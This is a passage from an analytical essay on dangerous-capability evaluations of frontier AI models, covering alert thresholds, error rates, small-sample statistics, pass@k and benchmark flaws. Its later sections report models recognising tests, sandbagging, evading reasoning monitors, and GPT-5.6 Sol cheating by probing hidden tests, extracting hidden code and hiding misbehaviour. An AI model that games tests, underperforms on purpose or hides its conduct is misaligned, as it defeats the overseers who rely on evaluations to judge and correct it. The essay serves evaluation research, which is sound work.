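Frequent releases make direct comparison harder. According to The Next Web's *Google releases Gemini 3.8 Flash and a cybersecurity variant limited to governments* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash came three weeks after 3.7 and was the third Flash release in six weeks. Expert red teaming alone can take weeks, so a developer could hardly repeat the full assessment for each release. Google DeepMind repeats it only when a new version has improved enough to cast doubt on the earlier verdict. Without a working alert, this approach relies heavily on quick tests to detect such an improvement.

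One remedy is a harder test with its own alert. Google DeepMind built its 13 multi-stage attacks because it expected the original challenges to become too easy for models. But to restore the margin, a developer would also need to set an alert score before any model takes the new test, and choose a higher score to represent the critical threshold. It might set the alert at 3 of 13 attacks and the critical threshold at 9. A model that solved 4 would then have passed the alert but still be 5 attacks short of the critical threshold, whereas an eleventh or twelfth success on the old challenges would not show how much margin remained.

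Google DeepMind called the result of 0 successes in 13 attacks preliminary and gave no alert score for the new set. A model that failed all 13 could still have a modest chance of succeeding on the next one. An alert based on completed stages of an attack would give earlier notice than one based on whole attacks.

A sceptic could argue that the harder test effectively raised the critical threshold. Gemini 3 Pro had solved nearly everything on the existing test, and the company based its reassuring verdict on a new one that the model failed completely. If a developer can always commission harder challenges, no model will ever reach the critical level.

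For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind has the stronger argument. Its critical level concerns substantial help with high-impact attacks, and complete attacks are a closer test of that than isolated exercises, which were only a rough proxy. But the same defence will be much weaker if models start to succeed at those attacks and the company then turns to a third, still harder set. It could guard against the suspicion that it is moving the threshold by publishing now what result on the 13 attacks would count as reaching the critical level.

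There can be good reasons to move either threshold. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a cyber capability that is advanced today may become commonplace defensive practice later, as people find and fix vulnerabilities. If better defences moved the critical threshold from 16-hour to 24-hour tasks, the same margin would move the alert threshold from 1.9-hour to 2.8-hour tasks. But the evidence for such a change would have to come from real defences, not from a new model's high score.

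A developer can also justify a higher alert threshold by showing that part of the margin has shrunk. If more realistic tests reduced the error factor from 2 to 1.5, the margin would fall to 6.4 and the alert threshold could rise to 2.5 hours. Whenever a company raises an alert threshold, outsiders can ask whether it has started testing more often, whether progress has slowed, or whether its elicitation or measurements have improved. If none of these has happened, the company has accepted less warning.

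Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached Google DeepMind's alert threshold for CBRN. The company couldn't at first rule out that the model had also reached the critical threshold, but concluded after further analysis that it hadn't. It then revised its framework to put more weight on the harm a model would add in the real world. Under the revised framework, Gemini 3 Pro didn't reach the alert threshold, even though it did significantly better than its predecessors on one group of biology benchmarks. Its performance on a test of virology troubleshooting wasn't significantly different from theirs.

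A model with more biological knowledge was below an alert threshold that an earlier model had crossed, most likely because the framework had changed. Google DeepMind considers the new version better calibrated to real harm. That may well be true, since answering questions correctly isn't the same as helping an amateur build a weapon. It also kept its safeguards in place. But it didn't publish the old and new alert scores, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change is better calibration and how much is lost warning time. By August 2026, another model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had triggered the alert.

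### Tracked levels and coloured lines

Google DeepMind's Tracked Capability Levels work differently from alert thresholds. They are thresholds for significant but not severe harm. The company has one for CBRN and one for stealth and situational awareness, but none for cyber, and says it may add more.

When a model reaches a tracked level, Google DeepMind has to judge whether the risk remaining after its safeguards is acceptable, as it does for a critical level. However, only a critical level requires a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough to use. For stealth and situational awareness, the company can also accept a model at the tracked level if it considers the model very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make those abilities dangerous.

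The framework defines alert thresholds only for critical levels. A model could therefore reach a tracked level without formal advance warning, though the company uses its early warning tests to estimate how close a model is.

The results for Gemini 3.7 Flash suggest that a tracked level cannot double as the alert for the critical level above it. The model reached the alert for the critical CBRN level, yet Google DeepMind ruled out the tracked CBRN level "with reasonable confidence". If the tracked level had been the only alarm, the company would have had no warning. A tracked level could still be useful in cyber, where the alert no longer distinguishes one model from the next. If it covered, say, attacks on small organisations with weak defences, it would show whether models could already cause significant harm in the long period before they can cause severe harm.

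The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses two lines for each risk. The yellow line is an early warning, and the red line marks intolerable risk. The lines divide models into three zones. Developers can release green-zone models in the ordinary way. Yellow-zone models need stronger safeguards and a controlled release, and development or use of red-zone models should stop.

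A yellow line thus requires more than Google DeepMind's alert, which calls for a closer look and a response plan but not necessarily new safeguards. Requiring safeguards at the lower line keeps people from learning to ignore it, but also increases the harm done by setting it too low. For biological and chemical risks, Shanghai AI Lab couldn't rule out that most of the models it studied were in the yellow zone, and it wanted more detailed threat modelling before claiming more. A developer that treated every such model as yellow would restrict many that might be harmless, but waiting for proof that a model had crossed the line would use up some of the time the line was meant to provide.

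## Calculating false positives and false negatives

However carefully a developer places its thresholds, a test can still put a model on the wrong side of them. The result and the model's true state can combine in four ways:

| | Model has reached the threshold | Model has not reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Test flags the model | True positive | False positive |
| Test clears the model | False negative | True negative |

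Sensitivity is the share of models above the threshold that a test flags, and specificity is the share of models below it that the test clears. A developer interpreting a result needs to know its predictive value, which is the probability that the result is right. Predictive value depends on sensitivity, specificity and the prior, the probability before the test that the model had reached the threshold.

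Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and a model has a 10% prior probability of being above the threshold. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be above the threshold, and the test would flag 80 of them and clear 20. Of the 900 below the threshold, it would flag 90 and clear 810. A flagged model would therefore have a 47% chance of being above the threshold (80 out of 170), and a cleared model a 2.4% chance (20 out of 830).

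| Prior | Chance that a flagged model is above the threshold | Chance that a cleared model is above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 47% | 2.4% |
| 30% | 77% | 8.7% |
| 50% | 89% | 18% |

As models improve, the prior probability that a model is above the threshold rises, so being cleared by the same test becomes less reassuring. The test may also get worse at detecting danger. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks and found that tests with a fixed computing budget can increasingly understate what newer models can do. If sensitivity fell to 60% while the prior rose to 30%, a cleared model would have a 16% chance of being above the threshold.

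Sensitivity is hard to measure because nobody has a large collection of models known to be above a critical threshold. As a partial substitute in cyber tests, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Safety case template for frontier AI* measuring how people of different skill levels score on the same tasks. If novices and trained apprentices get similar scores, the test is unlikely to show whether a model could raise a novice to an apprentice's level.

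A test's error rates also vary from model to model. Factory quality control has the same problem. *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (2026) shows that both error rates depend on the process's true capability and the sample size. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) calculates that a process exactly at the threshold passes about half the time.

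Suppose the threshold for an AI model is a true success rate of 50%, and testers flag any model that solves at least 13 of 25 tasks. They would flag a model at the threshold 50% of the time, one with a 60% success rate 85% of the time, and one with a 70% success rate 98% of the time. If they lowered the cutoff to 10 tasks, they would flag the model at the threshold 89% of the time, but they would also flag a model with a 40% success rate 58% of the time, up from 15%.

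### When to act on a probability

The developer has to decide what probability of danger justifies added safeguards. Let p be the probability that the model has reached the threshold, C_FP the cost of a false positive, and C_FN the cost of a false negative. Acting as if the model has reached the threshold has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and not acting has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Acting is better when p × C_FN is greater than (1 − p) × C_FP, which rearranges to:

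p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1/21, or about 4.8%. The cut-off is 17% if a miss is 5 times as bad, and 1% if it is 100 times as bad.

With the 4.8% cut-off and the test described above, a developer could release a model that passed without new safeguards if the prior was 10%, since the remaining probability is 2.4%. If the prior was 30%, the remaining probability is 8.7%, and the developer would need to add safeguards even though the model passed. Above a prior of about 18%, the developer should add safeguards whatever the result, so this test alone can't change the decision.

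The cost of a miss is the expected harm that safeguards would have prevented, minus the cost of the safeguards. Expected harm allows for the chance that nobody attempts an attack or that every attempt fails. Suppose a dangerous model without safeguards would cause $1.05 billion of expected harm, and safeguards that prevent all of it would cost $50 million in lost use. A miss then costs $1 billion, 20 times as much as a false alarm, so safeguards are justified if the probability that the model is dangerous is above 50/1,050, or 4.8%. If the safeguards would prevent only half the harm, this cut-off rises to 50/525, or 9.5%. Weak safeguards are therefore harder to justify for an equally dangerous model, which is a good reason to consider a stronger response, such as delaying the release.

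False alarms lead to lost defensive and scientific work as well as lost revenue. The UK AI Security Institute's May 2026 post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* notes that defenders have reported significant advances in finding vulnerabilities with recent models. If a model refuses to help them, some flaws will stay open for attackers to find. Biologists could lose help with vaccine research because their questions resemble those of someone making a weapon.

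A developer bears much of the loss from a false alarm, but the public bears most of the harm from a miss, so a developer that counts only its own losses will set the cut-off too high.

Narrower restrictions block fewer legitimate uses, so a lower probability can justify them. Google DeepMind's safeguards for Gemini 3 Pro still allowed the model to analyse known public exploits and discuss defensive coding. A developer could use a separate probability cut-off for each response, for example 1% for further testing, 5% for targeted refusals and 30% for withholding the model.

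Goemans and colleagues prefer a qualitative standard for acceptable risk, because linking test scores to a numerical standard would suggest more rigour than is currently possible. They also treat the acceptable level of risk as a value judgement that must account for a model's benefits. These are good reasons not to present 4.8% as a scientific finding, but the formula is also useful in reverse. A developer that releases a model without new safeguards, despite a 10% chance that it is above the threshold, is treating a miss as at most nine times as bad as a false alarm. Outsiders can then ask the developer to defend that ratio.

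### What a small sample can show

Developers often support a low probability with a short run of failures. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, solved none of Google DeepMind's 13 multi-stage attacks. If r is the share of comparable attacks the model could solve, and the 13 are independent, the chance of failing them all is (1 − r)¹³. The highest r that would produce this result at least 5% of the time is:

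r = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.21

At 95% confidence, the result is compatible with a model that can solve about a fifth of such attacks. The developer would need 59 failures in a row to bring this upper limit below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%.

The usual error bar doesn't show this uncertainty. Its width is proportional to the standard error √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed success rate and n the number of tasks, so it has zero width when a model fails every task. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested such intervals on simulated data. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and smaller samples gave worse results.

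Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, a formula that works better for small samples, or a Bayesian interval. A simple Bayesian version starts by treating every success rate as equally likely. After 13 failures, it gives a 95% probability that the true rate is below 19%.

The same problem occurs when a model solves every task. AISI's set of short cyber tasks includes only six that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. Six successes out of six are compatible with a true success rate as low as 61%, at 95% confidence. This helps explain why AISI reports a very wide upper range for the length of tasks the model can reliably complete.

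Graders make errors too. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) tests a statistical correction for an automated judge that catches 95% of the outputs it should flag but wrongly flags 5% to 75% of the others. The correction kept the chance of certifying an unsafe model below 5% throughout, but safe models became harder to certify as the judge's false-positive rate rose. To estimate the true rate, testers subtract the judge's false-positive rate from the measured rate, then divide by the difference between its true-positive and false-positive rates. Raising the false-positive rate from 5% to 50% cuts that difference from 0.90 to 0.45, which doubles the effect of random error in the measured rate.

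### Why more attempts can't replace more tasks

Google DeepMind's method gave Gemini 3 Pro up to 75 attempts at each cyber challenge. At 75 attempts for each of the 13 multi-stage attacks, there would be 975 failures, but they would cover only 13 different problems. It would therefore be a mistake to treat them as independent and conclude that the model's success rate is below 0.3%. The failures would be strong evidence about whether the model can solve those 13 problems, but much weaker evidence about whether it can solve others.

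Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of uncertainty. Their result for the standard error of an average score can be written as:

standard error = √((B + W/N) / M)

Here M is the number of tasks, N the number of attempts per task, B the variance in true success rates between tasks, and W the average variance between attempts at the same task. More attempts reduce only the W part. In one of their examples, an agent succeeds 20% of the time on three-quarters of tasks and 80% of the time on the rest, which gives B = 0.0675 and W = 0.16. The standard errors would then be:

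| Tasks | Attempts per task | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1 | 13 percentage points |
| 13 | 10 | 8.0 points |
| 13 | Unlimited | 7.2 points |
| 52 | 1 | 6.6 points |

Trying 52 tasks once each gives a more precise estimate than trying 13 tasks any number of times. The formula assumes that testers draw the tasks independently from the kind of work they care about. If the tasks don't represent that work, more attempts will make the estimate more precise but won't remove its bias.

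### The UK AI Security Institute's range results

AISI tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that an early version of the model completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI reported that a newer version completed it in 6 of 10.

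The 95% Wilson intervals for this apparent doubling overlap, at 11% to 60% for the early version and 31% to 83% for the newer one. If the two versions were equally capable, a gap at least this large would arise about 37% of the time. A developer with a threshold of completing half of the attempts would have cleared the early version and flagged the newer one on evidence that barely distinguishes them.

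Other evidence suggests that the newer version really was better. It completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, while the early version hadn't completed it at all. A small change alone means little. For example, The Decoder, a news site, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded on The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, while AISI's May post reported 3 of 10. Chance could easily produce one extra success.

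Counting completed steps gives more information per attempt. The early Mythos version averaged 22 of the 32 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 and never finished. But ten attempts on one range are repetitions of a single task, so even a narrow interval would apply only to that network. The ranges also have no active defenders, which makes them easier than many real targets.

### How repeated attempts change a result

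Counting any success raises a model's score, as with Meta's pass@10. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the general formula for k independent attempts, where p is the success rate per attempt:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 75 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 7% | 18% |
| 1% | 10% | 53% | 87% |
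| 5% | 40% | 98% | Almost 100% |

A model with a 1% chance of solving each of 12 challenges per attempt would solve about one of them on average if it had 10 attempts at each, and about ten if it had 200. Google DeepMind has used from 10 to 200 attempts, depending on the model and the difficulty. It gave 100 attempts to Gemini 2.5 Pro and 75 to Gemini 3 Pro, so extra attempts can't explain why the newer model scored higher. But Gemini 3 Pro had better tools and higher step limits, and the company acknowledges that the results aren't strictly comparable.

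The right number of attempts depends partly on whether an attacker can recognise a success. A hacker usually knows when a break-in has worked, but a novice following laboratory instructions may not find out for weeks which of several answers was correct. McFadyen and colleagues tested models on five benchmarks, with and without feedback on whether each answer was right. Repeated submissions improved performance on all five, and feedback mattered most on a set of expert questions and a set of programming tasks.

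Testers can also get the wrong result by averaging success rates across tasks before applying the formula. Suppose a model succeeds on 2% of attempts at half of the tasks and never at the other half. Its average success rate is 1%, so the formula predicts that it will solve 87% of tasks within 200 attempts at each. It would actually solve about 49%. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) avoids this error by using a beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities, to model how success rates vary between questions.

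A different error comes from putting an observed success rate straight into the formula. If a model succeeds once in 20 attempts, the formula gives a 40% chance of at least one success in ten. A random selection of ten of those 20 attempts would include the success half the time, so the better estimate is 50%. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) uses the general version of this calculation, where c is the number of successes in n attempts, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a:

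pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

On average, the simpler method underestimates the chance of success, so it makes a false negative more likely.

The Gemini 3 Pro report uses a related method for RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks with numerical scores instead of passes and failures. Google DeepMind estimated the best score the model could reach in 32 hours, divided into 16 attempts of two hours each. It ran each task 24 times, then used bootstrapping, repeatedly drawing samples of 16 runs and keeping the highest score from each. The spread of these best scores gave a confidence interval. For one task, the company used the average score instead, because the model couldn't see its own scores and so couldn't have picked its best attempt.

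Bootstrapping can't produce a score higher than the best of the 24 runs. If the sampling allows repeats, as is usual, 49% of samples will include the best run and 75% will include at least one of the best two, so the estimate depends heavily on one or two results. A model with a 3% chance of a breakthrough in each run would have a 39% chance of at least one in 16 attempts, but there is a 48% chance that none of the 24 test runs would contain one, in which case no bootstrap sample would either.

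### Combining several tests

Developers rarely rely on a single test, and the rule they use to combine results can matter more than the quality of any one of them. The table shows what happens with five tests, each with a 10% false-positive rate and 80% sensitivity:

| Rule for flagging a model | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Any test flags it | 41% | 0.03% |
| At least three tests flag it | 0.9% | 6% |
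| All five tests flag it | 0.001% | 67% |

Flagging a model on any positive result suits a low-effort first screen, because a model missed at that stage may not be tested further. Requiring all five results to be positive would be reckless if a miss is the worse error. A developer can accidentally apply a similar rule if it looks for a reason to dismiss each positive result.

Tests in series have the same weakness if only models that fail the first test are given the second. If the first test catches 95% of dangerous models and the second catches 80% of those that reach it, the two together catch only 76%.

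The table assumes the tests are independent, meaning that, for models in the same true state, an error on one test doesn't make an error on another more likely. In practice, tests often share a cause of error, such as too small a computing budget. Suppose there is a 10% chance that such a fault makes all five tests miss a dangerous model, and the tests are otherwise independent, with the same overall sensitivity of 80%. If one positive result is enough to flag a model, the miss rate then rises from 0.03% to 10%. If the tests always agreed, the extra four would add nothing, and all three rules would give 10% false alarms and 20% misses.

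Correlation between tests can therefore reverse a decision. With a prior of 30% and tests that each have 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, two independent clear results leave a 2.1% chance that the model is above the threshold, which is below the 4.8% cut-off for adding safeguards. If the second test always gives the same result as the first, the probability stays at 8.7% and the developer should still add safeguards.

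### Confidence in an inability argument

An inability argument, which holds that a model can't cause a certain harm, rests on several claims besides the test results. Goemans and colleagues' template for a cyberattack inability argument treats each claim as true or false, although they suggest assigning probabilities to the claims in future work.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies this to one part of the template, the claim that the developer could detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. The claim has seven components, all of which must hold. They cover monitoring, updating the safety case, fast shutdown, and the assumptions that connect the evidence to the conclusion.

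If the seven components are independent, confidence in the whole claim is the product of the confidences in each. With 90% confidence in each component, overall confidence would be only 48%. Reaching 95% overall would require about 99.3% in each. Barrett and colleagues expect this to be extremely difficult to achieve, and the seven components were only a fragment of the full argument.

Barrett and colleagues also used a more cautious method, which adds up the doubts about each component and subtracts the total from 100%. Seven doubts of 10% would leave 30% confidence. They list independence as an assumption of both methods, but this one is valid without it because the chance that at least one component fails can never be greater than the sum of the separate chances.

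When all seven components have to hold, a common cause of failure makes failures tend to happen together, so the chance that all seven hold is higher than the product of their individual probabilities. A common cause has the opposite effect on a set of tests in which any one could catch a dangerous model, because it makes them more likely to all miss it.

Even 95% confidence may not be enough to justify going without safeguards. With 95% confidence in the whole argument for a model's inability, there could still be up to a 5% chance that the model is above the threshold, slightly more than the 4.8% cut-off. Barrett and colleagues suggest that several different arguments for the same claim might help. Two independent arguments, each with a 10% chance of failing, would both fail only 1% of the time. If both relied on the same test results, they would not be independent and the 1% figure would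 not apply.

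## Why evaluations miss or overstate capabilities

Faults in tests can make a model look weaker or stronger than it is. Testers can find many of these faults by reading individual attempts as well as total scores.

### Too little elicitation

Evaluations most often miss a capability because testers get less out of the model than a determined user would. In McFadyen and colleagues' study of repeated attempts, a tester who allowed only one attempt would have understated the models' capabilities on all five benchmarks. But extra effort doesn't always help. For example, the extra reasoning computation that Google DeepMind gave Gemini 3.1 Pro did not. No standard correction will fit every kind of task, so developers have to measure the gain from extra effort for each one.

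Consistency and full elicitation can also conflict. For its AI research tests on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind used METR's agent software with minimal changes. Using common software makes models easier to compare, but leaves open how much better Gemini would have done with software tuned for it. A company that wanted to automate its research would do that tuning.

Evaluators can estimate how many solvable tasks they have missed by having two teams elicit the model separately. Suppose there are 40 tasks, and one team gets the model to solve 12 and the other 10, with 6 in common. Together they have shown that the model can solve 16. If the teams' successes are independent, the estimated number of solvable tasks is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20, which includes about four that neither team found. In practice both teams will tend to succeed on the easiest tasks, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate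 too low, but it is still a better guide than either team's own total.

Missing tools have a similar effect. Google DeepMind left out two AI research tasks because they needed internet access. One was to train a small language model to answer questions, and the other was to build software that helps a model solve programming problems. Leaving them out is fairer than scoring them as failures, but a real automated researcher would have internet access, and the remaining five tasks don't test what it would do with that access. Testers can guard against this by listing the tools a realistic user would have and marking every task that needs a missing tool as untested.

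### Refusals counted as inability

Suppose a model refuses 30 of 100 tasks and solves 42 of the other 70. Its score is 42% if testers count refusals as failures and 60% if they leave them out. Neither figure is reliable, because the refused tasks may be harder than the rest. Testers can instead run those 30 tasks on a version of the model that rarely refuses. If that version solves 12 of them, the better estimate is 54%.

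Developers and researchers now often arrange in advance to test models without some safeguards. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied a "railfree" version alongside the final one. The laboratory trial discussed below used models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

Vague answers are harder to interpret than open refusals. An incomplete answer, like those Gemini 3 Pro gave on biological and chemical weapons, can come from a model that doesn't know the details or from one trained to leave them out. Testers can separate the two by asking equally difficult but harmless questions from the same field. If the model is precise about those and vague only about dangerous subjects, it probably knows more than it has written.

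### When a model recognises a test

A model may behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested, and recent models recognize tests more often. According to thezvi, Gemini 4 Argon shows much higher awareness of evaluations, though the evidence is mixed on how much this affected the results. Google DeepMind's CBRN assessment of Argon includes a section on test recognition and deliberate underperformance. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the test environment.

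A model can also suspect a test without mentioning it. The blog remio reports that Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos includes results from tools that examine the model's internal activity. In about 29% of sessions, this activity was consistent with an unstated suspicion of being tested. The sessions tested behaviour, not dangerous skills, so the figure may not apply to capability tests. It does suggest that counting only written statements such as "this looks like a test" underestimates how often models suspect one.

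The effect of test recognition on a model's score depends on how the model behaves when it recognises a test. Suppose a model succeeds on 50% of tasks when it suspects nothing and 20% when it recognises a test. If it recognises 30% of the tests, its overall score is 41%. If its successor has the same skills but recognises 90% of them, the score drops to 23%, and a developer who looked only at the overall scores would think the new model was weaker. Recognition can also raise scores, because a model that thinks an exercise is a hacking competition may try harder or agree to things it would refuse elsewhere.

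To measure how recognising a test affects a model's results, testers can prepare two versions of each task, one with obvious signs of a test and one that resembles ordinary work, and compare the results. It is less reliable to compare attempts in which the model's output mentions a possible test with those in which it doesn't, because artificial-looking tasks may also be easier or harder. The paired comparison also fails if the model recognises both versions as tests.

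### Deliberate underperformance

A model's recognition that it is being tested becomes a more serious problem if the model uses it to fail on purpose. Anthropic covers both subjects in one system card section, "Sandbagging and situational awareness", which makes sense because a model that can't tell a test from real work would have to underperform everywhere to hide a capability.

Most of the misbehaviour METR saw in GPT-5.6 Sol's test results was cheating to get higher scores, which is some evidence that the model wasn't deliberately failing those tasks. It is weaker evidence about tests of dangerous skills, where a model might have learned that a high score leads to restrictions. METR also learned from OpenAI of incidents in which the model tried to deceive people or hide signs of its misbehaviour.

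METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and shared these incidents, because more dangerous, systematic tendencies would probably have come to light too. But it warns that a future model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, since training may have taught it to avoid detection. Few visible faults could then mean either that the model behaves well or that it hides its bad behavior. METR says outsiders can't tell which from a traditional pre-release evaluation, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

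Many developers rely on reading a model's written reasoning to catch deliberate underperformance. According to thezvi's review of Argon, the model can often evade this kind of monitoring when it has a reason to, but does worse on hard tasks as a result. That drop in performance helps protect against most kinds of harm, but much less against deliberate underperformance, where doing badly is the goal.

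Other signs don't depend on the model's reasoning. One is an odd pattern of failures. If a model has a 95% chance of solving each of five easy tasks, it will fail three or more only about 0.1% of the time, so that result needs explaining. Another is an unexpected drop in score from one model to the next. Gemini 3 Pro scored much lower than the Gemini 2.5 models on "Oversight Pattern", one of Google DeepMind's stealth tests, although it was stronger in most other fields. Nothing suggests that it did so on purpose, and poorly fitted prompts could also have lowered its score, but the drop is poor evidence that the ability itself had declined.

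Further training is a more direct check. Testers can train the model briefly on a few correct solutions and then test it on different tasks. If its score rises by much more than those examples could explain, the model probably had the ability already. Testers don't need to know whether the original low score came from deliberate failure or weak prompting. However, a model could in principle resist the training too, so a small rise doesn't rule out a hidden ability.

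### A benchmark with errors in both directions

SWE-bench Verified shows how a single test can understate and overstate ability at once. Its 500 problems come from real bug reports in open-source software. The model sees the report and the code, and passes if its fix satisfies tests it can't see. OpenAI called this kind of work a key component of the medium risk level for autonomy in its safety framework of the time (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024), so mistakes in the benchmark could affect a safety decision.

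By early 2026 progress on it had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the problems were at fault, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, or 82 problems:

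| Flaw | Share of audited problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand one particular way of writing the fix | 35.5% | The tests look for a function with a specific name that the bug report never mentions |
| Tests check for things the problem doesn't ask for | 18.8% | The original fix dealt with three bugs, but the problem describes only one |
| Other | 5.1% | |

In 2024, three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems to remove this sort of defect. The 500 problems that resulted still had these flaws.

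The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved all the others but none of these would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time. The slowdown in scores was therefore mainly due to flaws in the test, not to models reaching the limits of their ability.

The second fault, which pushed scores up, is that the problems and their solutions are public, and AI companies train models on public code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly specify. The model's reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced this parameter, and the model added it to its fix.

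OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns to vary its approach, and a separate judge checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't given away the answers. All three models could reproduce the original fix or specific wording for some problems. This method can show that a model has seen a problem, but not that it hasn't, because a model may have learned from a solution without being able to recite it.

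The two faults also reinforce each other. A model that works only from the description will fail tests that check for an unstated requirement, while a model that has seen the original fix may know what those tests check for. OpenAI found evidence that exposure helped for this reason, so on the flawed problems the benchmark was measuring memory more than programming skill.

Suppose a model scores 80.9%, about 404 problems, and the 418 problems outside the flawed group are sound. If it solved none of the flawed problems, it solved about 97% of the sound ones. If it solved 31 flawed problems from memory, as GPT-5.2 may have done, it solved about 89% of the sound ones. If memory also helped with the sound problems, its true success rate on them would be lower still. Nobody can correct the score without knowing what each model saw in training.

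The Decoder points out that OpenAI may have had a strategic interest in retiring a benchmark on which rivals, especially open models, looked good. But the audit also exposed OpenAI's own models, and the company published examples that other programmers can check.

### Graders that are too strict or too lenient

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The best models' score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then examined this benchmark too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, and withdrew its recommendation. An automated screen flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by researchers classed 200 of these as broken. Software engineers, five per task, reviewed the flagged tasks separately and classed 249 as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

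If no model could pass a broken task, the highest possible score would be about 70%. The best score was 80.3%, so at least ten points must have come from broken tasks. Some of those passes may be good work that happened to satisfy bad tests. Others may come from lenient grading, since the tests for some tasks cover too little of the requested feature and an incomplete fix can pass.

The engineers chose this fault as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents did so in only 4.1%. This difference is a concern for developers who use one AI model to grade another, because software that reviews answers may be better at noticing that a correct answer failed than that an incomplete one passed. Testers can check a grader by giving it deliberately incomplete solutions and several correct ones written in different ways. They can then use its error rate in each direction in the correction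 for judges' errors described earlier.

Leaked tasks need other checks. OpenAI recommends password protection for published test sets and strict use of canary strings, unique markers that let developers filter a test out of their training data. Privately written tasks are safer but expensive. A cheaper option is to build tasks from events that happened after a model's training data ends. Argon's training data ends in March 2026, for instance, so a bug that someone discovered and fixed that June can't be in it. The fix may still resemble an older one, though, and the task will stay unseen only until the next model is trained.

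### When the scoring rule decides the finding

A model can also get a high score through a shortcut that the testers didn't intend, as Gemini 3 Pro did on two cyber challenges. METR had a much larger problem with GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol used its interim submissions to find out about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected such behaviour more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimate then depended on what to do with these attempts:

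| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. If time horizons double every four months, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress. The choice of rule also changes how the model ranks against others. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, whereas the other two rules would put it far ahead of Opus. The 11.3-hour estimate would also fall below the critical threshold of 16-hour tasks in the earlier example, while the other two would exceed it.

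Each rule for scoring cheating attempts has a fault. Counting them as failures treats the model as unable to do a task that it might have done honestly if the shortcut had been closed. Counting them as successes credits the model with programming work it never did. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a model at this level, which is why the interval is so wide.

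The threat model can help evaluators decide how to score a model that finds the answers instead of solving the task. Finding the answer key shouldn't count as success in a test of whether a model can do a researcher's job. But in a test of whether it can break into systems, extracting hidden code from the test environment is evidence of that skill, and scoring it as a plain failure would discard that evidence. A developer could reasonably record the same attempt as a failure in one row of a capability profile and as a warning in another.

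METR considers none of its three figures robust. It instead used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. This is a sensible fallback, but a trend can't show whether a particular model has departed from it, and OpenAI, the company under assessment, supplied the scores. OpenAI also had to approve the post, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

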